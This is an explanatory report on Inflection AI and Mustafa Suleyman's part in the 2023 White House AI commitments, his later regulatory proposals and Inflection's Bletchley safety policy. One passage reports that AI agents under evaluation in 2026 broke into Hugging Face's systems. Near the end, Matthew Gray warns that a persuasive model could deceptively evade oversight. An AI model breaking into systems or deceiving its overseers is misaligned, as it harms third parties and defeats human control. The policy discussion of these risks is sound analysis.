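# Mustafa Suleyman and Inflection AI in the 2023 White House Commitments and the Bletchley Summit

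## Inflection and the White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 seven American technology companies made eight voluntary promises to the White House about the safety, security and trustworthiness of artificial intelligence. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Inflection was a start-up in Palo Alto, California, with about 40 employees and one product. Its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, spent the next few months urging governments to go further, and in November 2023 the company took part in the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

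Suleyman, a British entrepreneur, helped found DeepMind in 2010, a London laboratory that became one of the world's leading AI developers. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Suleyman ran its applied work until 2019, when he moved to a policy job at Google itself. He left in early 2022 and started Inflection with Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and the researcher Karén Simonyan.

### A small company with a large computer

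Inflection launched Pi, short for "personal intelligence", on 2 May 2023 as a chatbot for friendly conversation and advice. While promoting it, Suleyman dwelt on its limitations, which Kahn (2023), in *DeepMind cofounder’s new A.I. chatbot is a good listener*, found jarring to hear from a founder. Two days after the launch, the White House called in the heads of the leading AI companies. The attendance list published by the White House (2023) includes Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google, but not Suleyman.

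The main changes at Inflection AI between May and July were in its funding and its access to chips. In June the company announced that it had raised $1.3 billion from Microsoft, Hoffman, Bill Gates, Eric Schmidt and the chipmaker Nvidia, bringing its total to $1.525 billion. Bloomberg's *Inflection AI Raises $1.3 Billion From Reid Hoffman, Bill Gates and Nvidia* cited a source who valued the company at $4 billion. Inflection and its partners were building a cluster of 22,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips that developers then used to train their largest models. The company expected the cluster to rank second on the standard list of the world's supercomputers.

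In 80,000 Hours' *Mustafa Suleyman getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, a podcast interview from around the start of September 2023, Suleyman said that Inflection had 6,000 H100 chips running and would have all 22,000 running by December. The monthly additions he quoted, 1,000 to 2,000 chips, would have been too few to meet that date. He also expected Inflection to train models 100 times larger than the frontier models of the time within 18 months.

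A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or beyond the capability of the best models of its time. The British government used much the same definition for its summit, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Informative preparatory papers on state of frontier AI and potential safety risks* (2023). Inflection was close to the frontier in summer 2023 but had not reached it. Inflection AI's technical memo *Inflection-1* (2023) ranked the model behind Pi below only OpenAI's GPT-4 and the largest version of Google's PaLM 2. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, Inflection-1 scored 72.7%, against 78.3% for PaLM 2 and 86.4% for GPT-4.

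The White House does not seem to have explained why it chose these seven companies. The July fact sheet, reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), calls them all "leading" without saying what qualifies a company as such. The most likely reason for Inflection's inclusion is that the commitments concerned models that had not yet been built. A company with that much money and that many chips on order could plausibly build one, regardless of its headcount.

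### The eight commitments

The official text, the White House's *Ensuring, Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), sorts the promises under safety, security and trust.

The first commitments concerned safety. Companies agreed to red-team their models before major public releases, which means deliberately trying to make them behave harmfully or fail, using both their own staff and independent experts. They would test whether a model made biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to acquire, whether it could find or exploit software vulnerabilities, what it could do when connected to tools or physical systems, whether it could copy itself, and whether it discriminated. They also promised to research how models reach their decisions and how to make them harder to misuse. Commentary from CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, welcomed the emphasis on outside testers because no straightforward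 method existed for finding all of a model's dangerous capabilities. Researchers had already turned an AI tool for discovering medicines into one that proposed thousands of potential chemical weapons.

The other safety commitment was to share information. Each company would set up or join a forum for developing common safety standards. Under the commitment's loose wording, the forum "can facilitate" the exchange of information on new capabilities, emerging threats and attempts to get around safeguards, so a company could join, share little and still technically keep its promise.

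The companies also made security commitments, the first of which was to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers in a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. This commitment is worded more exactly than any other in the document. Companies had to limit access to staff whose jobs required it, run a programme for detecting insider threats, and store the weights in a secure environment. They could still choose to publish their weights, as Meta was doing. The companies also promised to offer bounties, prizes or contests to outsiders who reported flaws that testing had missed, or to add their AI systems to existing bug bounty schemes.

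Four commitments fell under trust. Under one of them, companies would develop watermarks or records of origin for AI-generated sound and images, plus tools for checking whether a piece of content came from their own systems. Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* described this as covering text too, but the official wording covers only audio and visual content and exempts the default voices of AI assistants. Since Pi offered little besides text and voice conversation, this commitment would have required almost no changes to Inflection's existing product.

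In a more demanding commitment on public reporting, companies would publish a report for every significant new release, covering the safety evaluations they had run, the model's limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. They could withhold findings on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. The remaining two commitments were broad. Companies would prioritise research on societal risks, including discrimination, privacy and the protection of children. They would also support the development of frontier AI for problems such as climate change, early cancer detection and cyber threats, and help to train students and workers.

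Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They judged the wording of the commitments often too vague to determine whether a company had kept them, so they first had to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators of their own.

### Which models the promises covered

A scope clause near the top of the July text limited any commitment that mentioned particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House gave GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. Those commitments therefore covered no chatbot that the public could use on the day of the announcement. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine concluded in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments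 from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that the promises would bind only the next generation of models.

Somewhat oddly, the clause limited only the most concrete commitments to future models. The duties on red-teaming new releases, weight security, bounties, watermarking and public reports all refer to models or systems "in scope" or "within scope". The vaguest commitments, on information sharing, research on societal risks and work on society's great challenges, have no such wording, so they applied from the start.

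The clause mattered a good deal for Inflection. By the company's own ranking, Inflection-1 fell below the threshold, and its successor may have too. In *Inflection-2* (2023), an announcement from that November, Inflection AI called the new model the second most capable language model in the world, behind one rival that was almost certainly GPT-4. On a strict reading of the July text, then, Inflection could sign in July, release a much better model in the autumn, and still not have to red-team it or report on it publicly. Other readings are possible because the White House had not defined "more powerful".

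In September the administration changed the clause. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records that senior officials convened more companies to announce a second round of commitments. Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to 16. The new text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covers any generative model more powerful than the most advanced one the same company has already produced. Several of the new companies, such as Adobe and Salesforce, were not competing to build the strongest model in the world, so the July wording might never have applied to them. Inflection-2 would clearly count under the September wording, since it was stronger than Inflection-1. The September text leaves unclear whether the new clause replaced the old one for the original seven companies.

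The September version also loosened some duties. Red-teaming and information sharing now had to be consistent with privacy law and contractual obligations, and testers needed to examine the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

Neither version provided for inspections or penalties. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, but Wang and colleagues point out that the White House created no mechanism for monitoring them in the meantime. Axios reported on the day of the announcement that there were no benchmarks for judging compliance and that officials could not give a timeline for company reports or outside checks.

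### What Inflection said on the day

Inflection published its own statement, *The precautionary principle* (2023), on 21 July. It opens by warning that at some point in the next decade, without real guardrails and new technical advances, an AI might quickly become better than people at every conceivable cognitive task. It describes the challenge as keeping such systems under meaningful human control. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Suleyman said that he used "ten years" to mean the medium term, which is too far off to predict precisely, and not as a point estimate. Over the next few years, people misusing AI worried him more than AI acting on its own, though he gave a "nontrivial percentage" to some kind of existential threat within the decade.

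The statement then expresses impatience with safety work, describing it as "stuck" in ideas and meetings, bureaucratic wrangling, academic journals, and breathless op-eds and Twitter threads, with too little tangible progress compared with the hype and panic. This was a complaint about the AI safety field as much as about governments. It helps explain why Suleyman valued even a weak agreement, because the companies had at least written down what they would do.

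Inflection singled out three of the commitments:

- red-teaming, where it said that its safety team continuously tested its models and worked with outside experts;
- public honesty, where it pointed to a list of Pi's known limitations and promised a paper on the safety of its systems;
- information sharing, where it said that it would pass key findings on risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards to companies and governments.

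Inflection's statement went further on testing and sharing than the White House text required. The company wrote that it would red-team "everything", with no exception for models below the frontier, and that it *will* share information, whereas the official text mentions only a forum that can help with sharing. Suleyman spoke similarly after the meeting with President Biden, calling it "a pretty significant commitment" to let red-teamers try to break Inflection's models and then share their methods with competing developers (Associated Press story reprinted in Carrier Management, 2023). Inflection's statement did not give comparable space to model-weight security, bounties or watermarking.

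Inflection called the announcement of the agreement "a small but positive first step" and a basis for doing more. It acknowledged that work to make AI safe was still in its earliest phase and said it wanted a legal ban on AI in elections. It also hoped that voluntary measures would eventually lead to comprehensive regulation.

### The first reactions

Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete", according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023). Critics mostly accepted that the promises were sensible but doubted that companies would keep them without a law. In *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wrote that voluntary commitments were not enough for Big Tech and called on Congress and regulators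 to set enforceable rules. Paul Barrett of New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights was more positive, telling VentureBeat that the commitment to thorough testing before release was an important first step because the alternative was to wait for problems to surface among the public. He also wanted prompt legislation, because nobody could enforce the commitment.

James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, pointed to the industry's record. He said in Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I. safety rules* (2023) that many technology companies do not "walk the walk" on voluntary pledges, and he told Axios that social media had shown how much of such talk was lip service. This evidence concerned other promises by partly different companies, so it could not settle what these seven would do. It was still the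 best evidence available in July 2023, since the White House had set up no way of collecting more.

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected to the process. She argued, in a story that Carrier Management carried, that companies negotiating behind closed doors will not volunteer for anything that threatens their business models. The text of the commitments partly supports her argument, since it left out copyright, jobs, competition and the environmental impact of building models. However, the White House had also consulted 20 other governments on the commitments, and Vice President Harris had met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders earlier that month to discuss the risks of AI.

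Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University and former White House adviser, defended voluntary efforts as one tool alongside legislation and executive orders. He argued, in remarks quoted by VentureBeat, that such efforts teach companies how to organise internally for AI governance and show that guardrails do not end innovation. A firm that has already hired red-teamers and set up a reporting process will find it easier to comply with a law, and has one fewer reason to fight it. Axios raised the opposite possibility, that the pledges would become an excuse to delay the tougher bills already before Congress. Both effects are plausible, and in July nobody could know which would be stronger. A White House official told reporters that the commitments did not remove the need for legislation.

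Some observers doubted Inflection in particular. *What do we know about Mustafa Suleyman's position on AI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, judged that the company planned much less for misalignment (a model pursuing goals its makers did not intend) than Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepMind, and that it seemed to have no safety plan. The White House commitments would not have required the company to have such a plan.

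Suleyman agreed with the critics that legislation was needed. He told 80,000 Hours that some of the voluntary commitments should become legally mandatory, which is close to what Barrett had asked for. But he disagreed with them about the value of the meeting. He told the Associated Press that getting fierce competitors into one room was "a big deal" in itself, and that by being "at the table" Inflection could push safety to the front of the discussion.

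## What Suleyman asked governments to do next, August to October 2023

Suleyman did not think the July promises were enough either. *The AI power paradox* (Suleyman, 2023), a *Foreign Affairs* essay he wrote with the political scientist Ian Bremmer, called them welcome but "no substitute" for binding national and international rules. It came out on 16 August, less than four weeks after the White House announcement. Over the next ten weeks, while promoting his book *The Coming Wave*, he proposed new laws, a condition on chip sales and an international panel of experts.

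In a book excerpt, *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, Suleyman (2023) called the overall aim containment, meaning a combination of technical, social and legal controls on a technology. He argued that regulation was necessary but not enough, because it does not stop accidents or determined criminals, and because every country wants to lead in the technology it is trying to restrain.

### Audits, weapons and elections

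When 80,000 Hours asked what the law should require of the major AI labs, Suleyman put scale audits first. These would check how large a company's latest model is. The July commitments contained nothing like this. He had already been calling on Twitter for outside scrutiny of the largest training runs, starting with "Scale & Capabilities Audits". Zach Stein-Perlman collected these posts in a reply to Leong's online forum question, *What do we know about Mustafa Suleyman's position on AI Safety?* (2023).

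The simplest measure of scale is the amount of computation used in training. An auditor can estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran, without testing the model. Suleyman said that Inflection published its chip numbers so that outsiders could make this estimate, and he wanted Google DeepMind to disclose the figure for Gemini, its next model.

A model's size is only a rough guide to what it can do, as Suleyman's own figures show. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, or weights, in 2020, and three years later developers were getting similar results with about 2 billion. He added that the computation needed for training had not fallen nearly as much, which is a good reason to audit computation rather than parameters. The *Foreign Affairs* essay went further and called for regulators to have direct access to the core technology.

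He was less sure who should do the auditing. Academics were one option, but a doctoral student who had seen inside one lab might soon take a job at a competitor. He preferred penetration testers, consultants whom companies hire to break into their systems. He had discussed the idea with Jen Easterly, the head of the US cybersecurity agency. Penetration testers' work already requires them to keep secrets, and they could still say publicly whether a company met a standard. But they have a reason to please the companies that hire them, so a regulator would probably have to choose or pay them.

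Part of this happened quickly. On 12 October Suleyman told The Economic Club of New York (2023) that he expected an executive order "enshrining" the voluntary commitments within a month or two. President Biden signed one on 30 October. It required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the government. This was disclosure rather than an audit, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Suleyman, was still calling for an American watchdog with the power to screen the most advanced models, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

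Second, Suleyman asked for limits on harmful capabilities. In the July commitments, companies had only agreed to test for such dangers. He wanted a rule against models making it easier for non-specialists to build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or ordinary bombs. Developers would remove the relevant material from the training data and then train the model to refuse.

One objection is that the information is already on the web. Suleyman accepted this but said the question was how much risk a model adds. In his view, a model can coach a novice on where to find equipment and what to try when a laboratory step fails. He told 80,000 Hours that these capabilities were "pretty easy to document", but separating them from useful ones is harder. He and Bremmer had written in their essay that a system built to diagnose diseases might also be able to create one.

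He also wanted AI kept out of electioneering. In his view, Pi should not tell users who it would vote for, or even explain the difference between two candidates. He acknowledged the main objection, that such answers could be accurate and useful to voters, but still preferred to rule out all such uses. He agreed with his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, that some could return once people knew how to make them safe.

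Others had told Suleyman that a ban was naive because campaigners could use open models such as Llama 2. He replied that the large providers could at least forbid electioneering in their terms of service, which would make it a little harder and perhaps more of a taboo. This was much weaker than the legal ban he had called for on Twitter. He also seemed unsure how much the problem mattered. At the Economic Club he called synthetic election misinformation important, but urged the audience to think about what AI could do in five or ten years.

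The United States had not adopted the ban by December 2026. In February 2024 about 20 companies, including Inflection, signed a narrower accord at the Munich Security Conference on deceptive AI-generated audio, video and images of candidates and election officials. The accord does not cover a chatbot that compares two candidates' policies.

Suleyman thought companies should tell each other confidentially about weaknesses in their systems, with perhaps 60 days to fix them before the details became public. He left this practice out of his list of proposed laws and said that requiring it by law would be "a bit complicated". He did not explain why, but a law would have to specify which weaknesses companies must disclose and to which competitors, and each disclosure tells more people how to carry out an attack. He hoped that the Bletchley summit would encourage this kind of sharing and put some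 of the White House promises, including audits, "on a legislative path".

Suleyman's book made a more demanding proposal, that companies spend 20% of their research and development budgets on safety. Asked at the Economic Club whether this was realistic in such a competitive industry, he said that the spending should be compulsory and audited. Making it compulsory does address the competitive worry, since no company would fall behind by being the only one to pay. Inflection was not yet contributing much to the wider field. He told 80,000 Hours that, unlike OpenAI, it did not release moderation tools, but that it would hire people for that kind of work once it was bigger.

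He also wanted governments to license powerful AI systems, as they do aircraft. In Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, he said AI was doing no "real harm" yet and companies would welcome government involvement once models were 100 times larger than the current frontier. By his forecast for Inflection, models would reach that size around spring 2025.

### Selling chips only to companies that sign

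Suleyman made his most forceful proposal in the *Financial Times* on 1 September. He said the United States should require anyone buying Nvidia's chips to sign up to at least the White House commitments, "and more likely, more than that". TechCentral published an agency report of the interview the same day, *Google DeepMind founder wants US to enforce AI standards* (2023). Gordon (2023) quoted the interview at more length three days later in *U.S. should use Nvidia's powerful chips as a 'chokepoint' to force adoption*.

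A company that broke its July promises risked little more than embarrassment. Under this proposal, it could lose access to the hardware for its next model, and it would struggle to find a substitute because the industry depended on Nvidia. Suleyman called the chips "an incredibly practical chokepoint". The condition would also have extended the commitments from seven American companies to developers worldwide.

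The proposal was also politically attractive because officials could attach a safety condition to an export licence without waiting for a new AI law. Suleyman put the odds of Congress passing AI legislation at "very low", but the government already controlled chip exports, and in 2022 it had barred Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips to Chinese companies. Export licences do not cover sales inside the United States, where most of the leading developers were, so a rule for "any consumer" of the chips would have needed another legal basis. Suleyman told Axios that the thinking behind the export controls could apply at home too.

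The proposal's weak point was the promise buyers would sign. Threatening to cut off chips only works if someone notices a breach, and the White House had no means of monitoring compliance. Most buyers could also have signed without changing anything, because the most concrete July commitments covered only models more powerful than the existing frontier. Most of the proposal's effect would therefore have had to come from the "more than that" Suleyman mentioned, meaning terms beyond the July commitments.

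Suleyman also described limits to chip controls. In their essay, he and Bremmer wrote that a model needs far fewer chips to run than to train, so governments can do little to stop it spreading once it exists. He told 80,000 Hours that Chinese companies had got around the controls by buying more of the weaker chips Nvidia could still sell them, a workaround he thought slowed them by 30% to 50%.

Suleyman had business interests both for and against the rule. Inflection had already signed, so the rule would have imposed nothing new on it while binding its competitors. But Nvidia was one of Inflection's investors, and Gordon reported that China accounted for up to a quarter of the chipmaker's data-centre revenue. Nvidia declined to comment on the idea.

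In August 2025 the Trump administration made a deal with Nvidia and its competitor AMD that granted licences to sell certain chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) warned that the administration could now use national security arguments and export licences as leverage over private companies. Suleyman's plan depended on the same kind of leverage. The deal suggests that the US government had this leverage, but also that a government might prefer to use it for something other than safety.

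### A climate panel for AI

Suleyman's most frequent proposal was an international panel on AI. The *Foreign Affairs* essay called for a body similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which does no original research but gathers scientists' findings and gives governments regular assessments. The AI panel would advise on questions as basic as what AI is and what problems it poses.

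That essay described two stronger arrangements alongside the panel. In one, the United States and China would agree on guardrails, and a third party could monitor chips and data centres under that agreement. In the other, a "Geotechnology Stability Board" would respond to AI crises and could have dangerous models taken offline. It would be based on the body that watches for threats to the world's financial system.

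By October, the panel was Suleyman's only remaining proposal. In *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, a *Financial Times* article published on 19 October, Suleyman (2023) and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google and an investor in Inflection, proposed an International Panel on AI Safety in time for the Bletchley summit. Eight days later, seven authors, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, published a fuller version through the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington.

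*Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) called for a panel that would report regularly on which models existed, what they could do, who was using them and where they might be in three years. Computer scientists would run it, not diplomats or political appointees. It would cover only safety and security, and would develop benchmarks that countries would recognise. It would have no power to regulate or make policy. The proposal left open how to fund the panel, persuade countries to join and keep it out of political fights.

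The panel would have depended heavily on the companies it was assessing, since they did much of the most advanced work. Suleyman and Schmidt hoped that companies would report to a body they trusted before any law required it. If companies refused, the panel would have had to rely on public information. The Carnegie version promised to protect companies' intellectual property so that they would share more, but this protection might have limited what the panel could publish.

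spiked's *AI hysteria is out of control* (2023) objected that the experts were themselves the source of the most exaggerated claims about AI. A panel of them would only give official standing to a fearful, technocratic view, and bad regulation would follow. This is a fair warning about who gets appointed, though governments would have needed technical advice from somewhere.

The panel could also delay regulation. In August Suleyman had written that voluntary pledges could not replace law. In October he and Schmidt wrote that politicians first had to understand what they were regulating, rather than rush into over-regulation. The two positions are compatible if the panel works quickly, but the IPCC takes several years over each full assessment. A company that wanted to delay regulation could have supported the October article.

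Something close to the panel now exists in two forms. The first is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and its two full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. Like the panel Suleyman described, it reviews existing research and does not recommend particular policies.

The second is a United Nations panel, which the General Assembly established in August 2025. It has 40 members from all regions, with Bengio as one of its co-chairs, and first met in March 2026. Its preliminary report of 1 July 2026 covered much more than safety. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven areas, including the economy, human rights and culture. The Carnegie proposal would have left such subjects to others.

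The UN panel has not avoided politics. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argued that such a body must be free from political influence but understand politics well enough to be useful to governments. Salvaggio (2026) complained in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the panel's report defines AI without mentioning the people who design and train it, and that this attempt at neutrality is itself political. Suleyman and Bremmer had wanted defining AI to be one of their own panel's first jobs.

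Suleyman should not be credited with either body, because others wanted the same thing in 2023. Hassabis, for example, backed an IPCC-like body soon after the *Financial Times* article, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*. Still, this idea came closer to happening than anything else Suleyman proposed that autumn.

### Misuse first, loss of control later

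Most of these proposals reflect Suleyman's view that misuse was a nearer danger than loss of control. He told 80,000 Hours that two capabilities could bring loss of control sooner than his rough estimate of ten years. One was autonomy, where a model sets its own goals and uses tools without human oversight. The other was recursive self-improvement, where a model rewrites its own code or retrains itself. He said Inflection was working on neither.

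This emphasis was partly tactical, because he had found that talk of superintelligence put policymakers off, while national security officials quickly understood misuse. When Wiblin pressed him, he agreed that misalignment was "a super critical issue" and needed ten times as many researchers. His public proposals may therefore understate how much misalignment worried him.

His forecasts were not very consistent. The August essay said that developers would probably "soon" create systems that could improve themselves. In October he told the Economic Club that within about two years models would use software tools, make phone calls and send emails. An assistant that sends an email on request is not choosing its own goals, but each step of this kind removes some human oversight.

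Events have moved faster than the ten-year estimate. In summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI studied the incident in its first thematic brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief describes three conditions that came together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, so it does not refute what Suleyman said about existential threats, but it is evidence against treating autonomy as a problem for the 2030s.

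### Open release

Suleyman opposed the open release of future models' weights because he feared misuse. He thought sufficiently capable models would give small groups, or even individuals, powers that only states had held before. He did not object to the open models of 2023, and said of Meta's Llama 2 that it was "actually good that they're out there".

His timeline was again unclear. On Twitter he had warned of catastrophe from "naive open source" in 20 years. But he told 80,000 Hours that the danger lay in models 100 to 10,000 times larger than those available then. He also said that developers would train models 1,000 times larger within three years, and that open models would stay two or three years behind the frontier. Together these figures imply that dangerous open models would arrive around 2028 or 2029.

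He had less to say about how to stop them. The stability board in the *Foreign Affairs* essay would have had the authority to take down an extremely dangerous model or direct national authorities to do so. But people can copy a model within hours, and the same essay noted that Meta's first Llama model had leaked within days of its debut. Suleyman's answer to Axios was that the internet is "quite a well-policed environment". Policing can reduce the spread of banned material without ending it, which may not be enough if a single copy can do great harm. Talking to 80,000 Hours, he accepted a critic's comparison of the task to stopping the rain by catching it in your hands, and said only that people needed to start discussing the problem.

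The other objection was that limits on open release would protect companies like his own. Inflection had raised over a billion dollars to build closed models, and free alternatives threatened that investment. Suleyman conceded the point, calling his position "a bit of a total conflict of interest", but said he still believed he was right and hoped other people would make the argument too. Wiblin, who had no AI company, then agreed with him. Suleyman's conflict of interest does not make his argument wrong, but it is a reason for someone else to decide where the limit falls. His defence of Llama 2, which was already competing with Inflection's models, counts slightly in his favour.

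### Joining the race

80,000 Hours asked him whether Inflection was speeding up the race he warned about. In his book, he called for ways to buy time and slow down, but he told the Economic Club that Inflection would beat GPT-4 on every benchmark by the end of the year and train a model ten times larger by the spring.

Suleyman replied that a larger chatbot was not dangerous in itself. He also thought the commercial and political incentives were so strong that others would build these models whatever Inflection did. He said he would step back if autonomy or self-improvement ever required developers to. He had told 80,000 Hours that Inflection was not trying to build superintelligence. By November 2025 he was running AI at Microsoft, and in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) he announced that he was working towards it.

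The argument about incentives is plausible for a company of 40 people, but every developer can make it, and if they all do, nobody slows down. Inflection was also adding to the race, whether or not it influenced its competitors, by buying thousands of scarce chips and telling audiences how soon it would overtake GPT-4.

His other defence was that taking part in the White House talks let Inflection shape the outcome. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that Inflection was too small to affect the race, although a company can have more influence as one of seven in negotiations than as one of many in a market. Taking part did get him a hearing, but it is harder to tell what he achieved in July, because the companies and officials negotiated in private and the text they produced contained neither scale audits nor a rule on elections.

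## Inflection and Suleyman at Bletchley Park

In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, the British Technology Secretary, asked the leading AI developers to set out their safety policies in time for the summit. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists the nine areas she wanted them to cover. Six overlap with the White House commitments, including red-teaming, the security of model weights and channels for outsiders to report flaws. The other three cover how a company watches for misuse after release, controls what goes into its training data, and manages risk as its models become more capable.

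Inflection responded late to the UK government's request for safety policies. The government's notice of 27 October, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, names six companies but not Inflection, whose policy is dated 30 October, two days before the summit opened. In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (So8res, 2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called Inflection "a late addition to the list", so the government may have asked it after the others.

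### The safety policy

Inflection AI's *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023) starts by proposing to reverse the Silicon Valley habit of "launch and iterate", in which technology companies release a product and fix it afterwards. Inflection wanted AI developers to "iterate and launch", testing a model many times before the public could use it, and wrote that it had worked this way from the beginning.

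An in-house safety team reviewed each model before launch, and Inflection could not release a model that failed. The team did not report to product or technical staff, and it could delay a launch or scrap a feature. This went beyond the White House commitments, which required companies to test their models but not to act on the results. Inflection did not explain whom the team reported to or whether Suleyman could overrule it. The standards Inflection named covered harmful information, hateful or discriminatory conduct, and explicit content in a chatbot's responses, but not dangerous capabilities such as a model copying itself or breaking into a computer.

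Outside experts did some of the red-teaming. Mental health professionals helped check how the models handled sensitive conversations, and another project examined whether the models posed a biosecurity risk. Inflection was expanding this work to cover chemical, radiological and nuclear dangers.

After a launch, the safety team monitored the service around the clock. "Tripwire" systems alerted on-call staff to suspicious patterns, such as a systematic effort to get past the model's safeguards, and the staff could then block the user. Since July the company had also run a closed bug bounty pilot, in which invited researchers looked for ordinary security holes and for prompts that made the model misbehave. The company wrote that the pilot had already led to faster fixes.

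Other parts of the policy were less detailed. Inflection declined to disclose all its security measures and called them competitive with the best in the field, a claim nobody outside the company could check. Its lawyers and chief executive reviewed all the training data it used, but the company did not mention removing material that could help someone build a weapon, although Suleyman had told 80,000 Hours only weeks earlier that developers should do so.

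Inflection also made some promises about what it would do next:

- open the bug bounty more widely to the public before the end of 2023;
- publish a more detailed technical safety paper, which it called its "next milestone" without giving a date, and which it had already promised in July;
- release research on the psychological and social effects of AI companions "as we enter 2024".

It was also setting up a process for publishing safety documentation with every new model. An outsider could later check these promises, unlike most of those in the White House text.

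The biggest gap was in the first of the nine areas, which the British government called responsible capability scaling. According to the notice of 27 October, a company should decide in advance at what level of dangerous capability it would slow down or pause until it had better safeguards. Inflection described a "disciplined, phased approach" with safety checks at every step, but it did not specify such a level. Its requirements applied only to launches, so the policy would not have stopped the company from training a larger model after a smaller one had failed its review. Even an unreleased model poses a risk because it can be stolen.

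Anthropic had already published a policy that tied stricter safeguards to defined levels of capability. Inflection had no such policy, and OpenAI was still writing its own. But few of Inflection's competitors were talking as openly about growth. Because Suleyman was planning models 100 times larger than those at the frontier, Inflection needed a stopping point more than most companies did.

### Matthew Gray's objection

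Gray, who had worked with Soares on the review of the other six policies, read Inflection's a little later and commented on it under Soares's post. He thought the company said the right things about red-teaming and security, but he was worried about its planned product, an adviser, companion and coach that would help people grow emotionally over years or even decades. Doing this well requires understanding human psychology and being able to change what people think and do. Gray argued that a model with these skills could also use them to evade oversight. He saw a high risk of deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others, and he found no research on this in the policy. He thought AI of this kind should wait until much later.

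The policy does not address Gray's question of whether a persuasive model might influence the people who are supposed to supervise it. The work with mental health professionals and the planned research in psychology and sociology both concern how Pi treats its users, which also matters but is a separate question. Gray's argument was speculative in 2023, and Pi was a fairly weak model that could not act outside a conversation. Still, Inflection was planning much stronger models with the same purpose, and the policy was the obvious place to discuss what might change as they grew.

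### The G7 code

On the same day, 30 October, Inflection backed a third set of voluntary rules, a code of conduct that the G7 governments had drawn up under Japan's presidency for developers of advanced AI. Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* listed all eleven of the code's actions and supported every one.

Most of the code's provisions repeated the White House commitments, and Inflection presented this as the code's appeal because it would extend the same promises beyond the United States. A few new provisions asked developers to publish their policies for governing AI and managing risk, help develop international technical standards, and protect personal data and intellectual property in the material they fed their models. The code was voluntary, so it broadened Inflection's commitments more than it strengthened them.

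### The first day

About 150 people attended the summit at Bletchley Park, the country house where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. The UK government's guest list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes Inflection AI among some 40 companies and industry groups, from OpenAI and Nvidia to the Chinese firms Alibaba and Tencent. It also includes universities, civil society groups and international organisations.

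On 1 November, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either because people misuse them or developers fail to control them. They were most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They gave developers of frontier models "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities.

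The governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop policies suited to their own circumstances, support a network of safety researchers and meet again in 2024. They set no rules for companies or limits on models. The achievement was mostly diplomatic, since China and the United States had signed the same description of the danger.

Eight roundtables took up the rest of the day. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises each but names only the chairs, so Suleyman's contributions are not public. One chair was Tino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. He and Suleyman had co-written the proposal for an international panel the week before.

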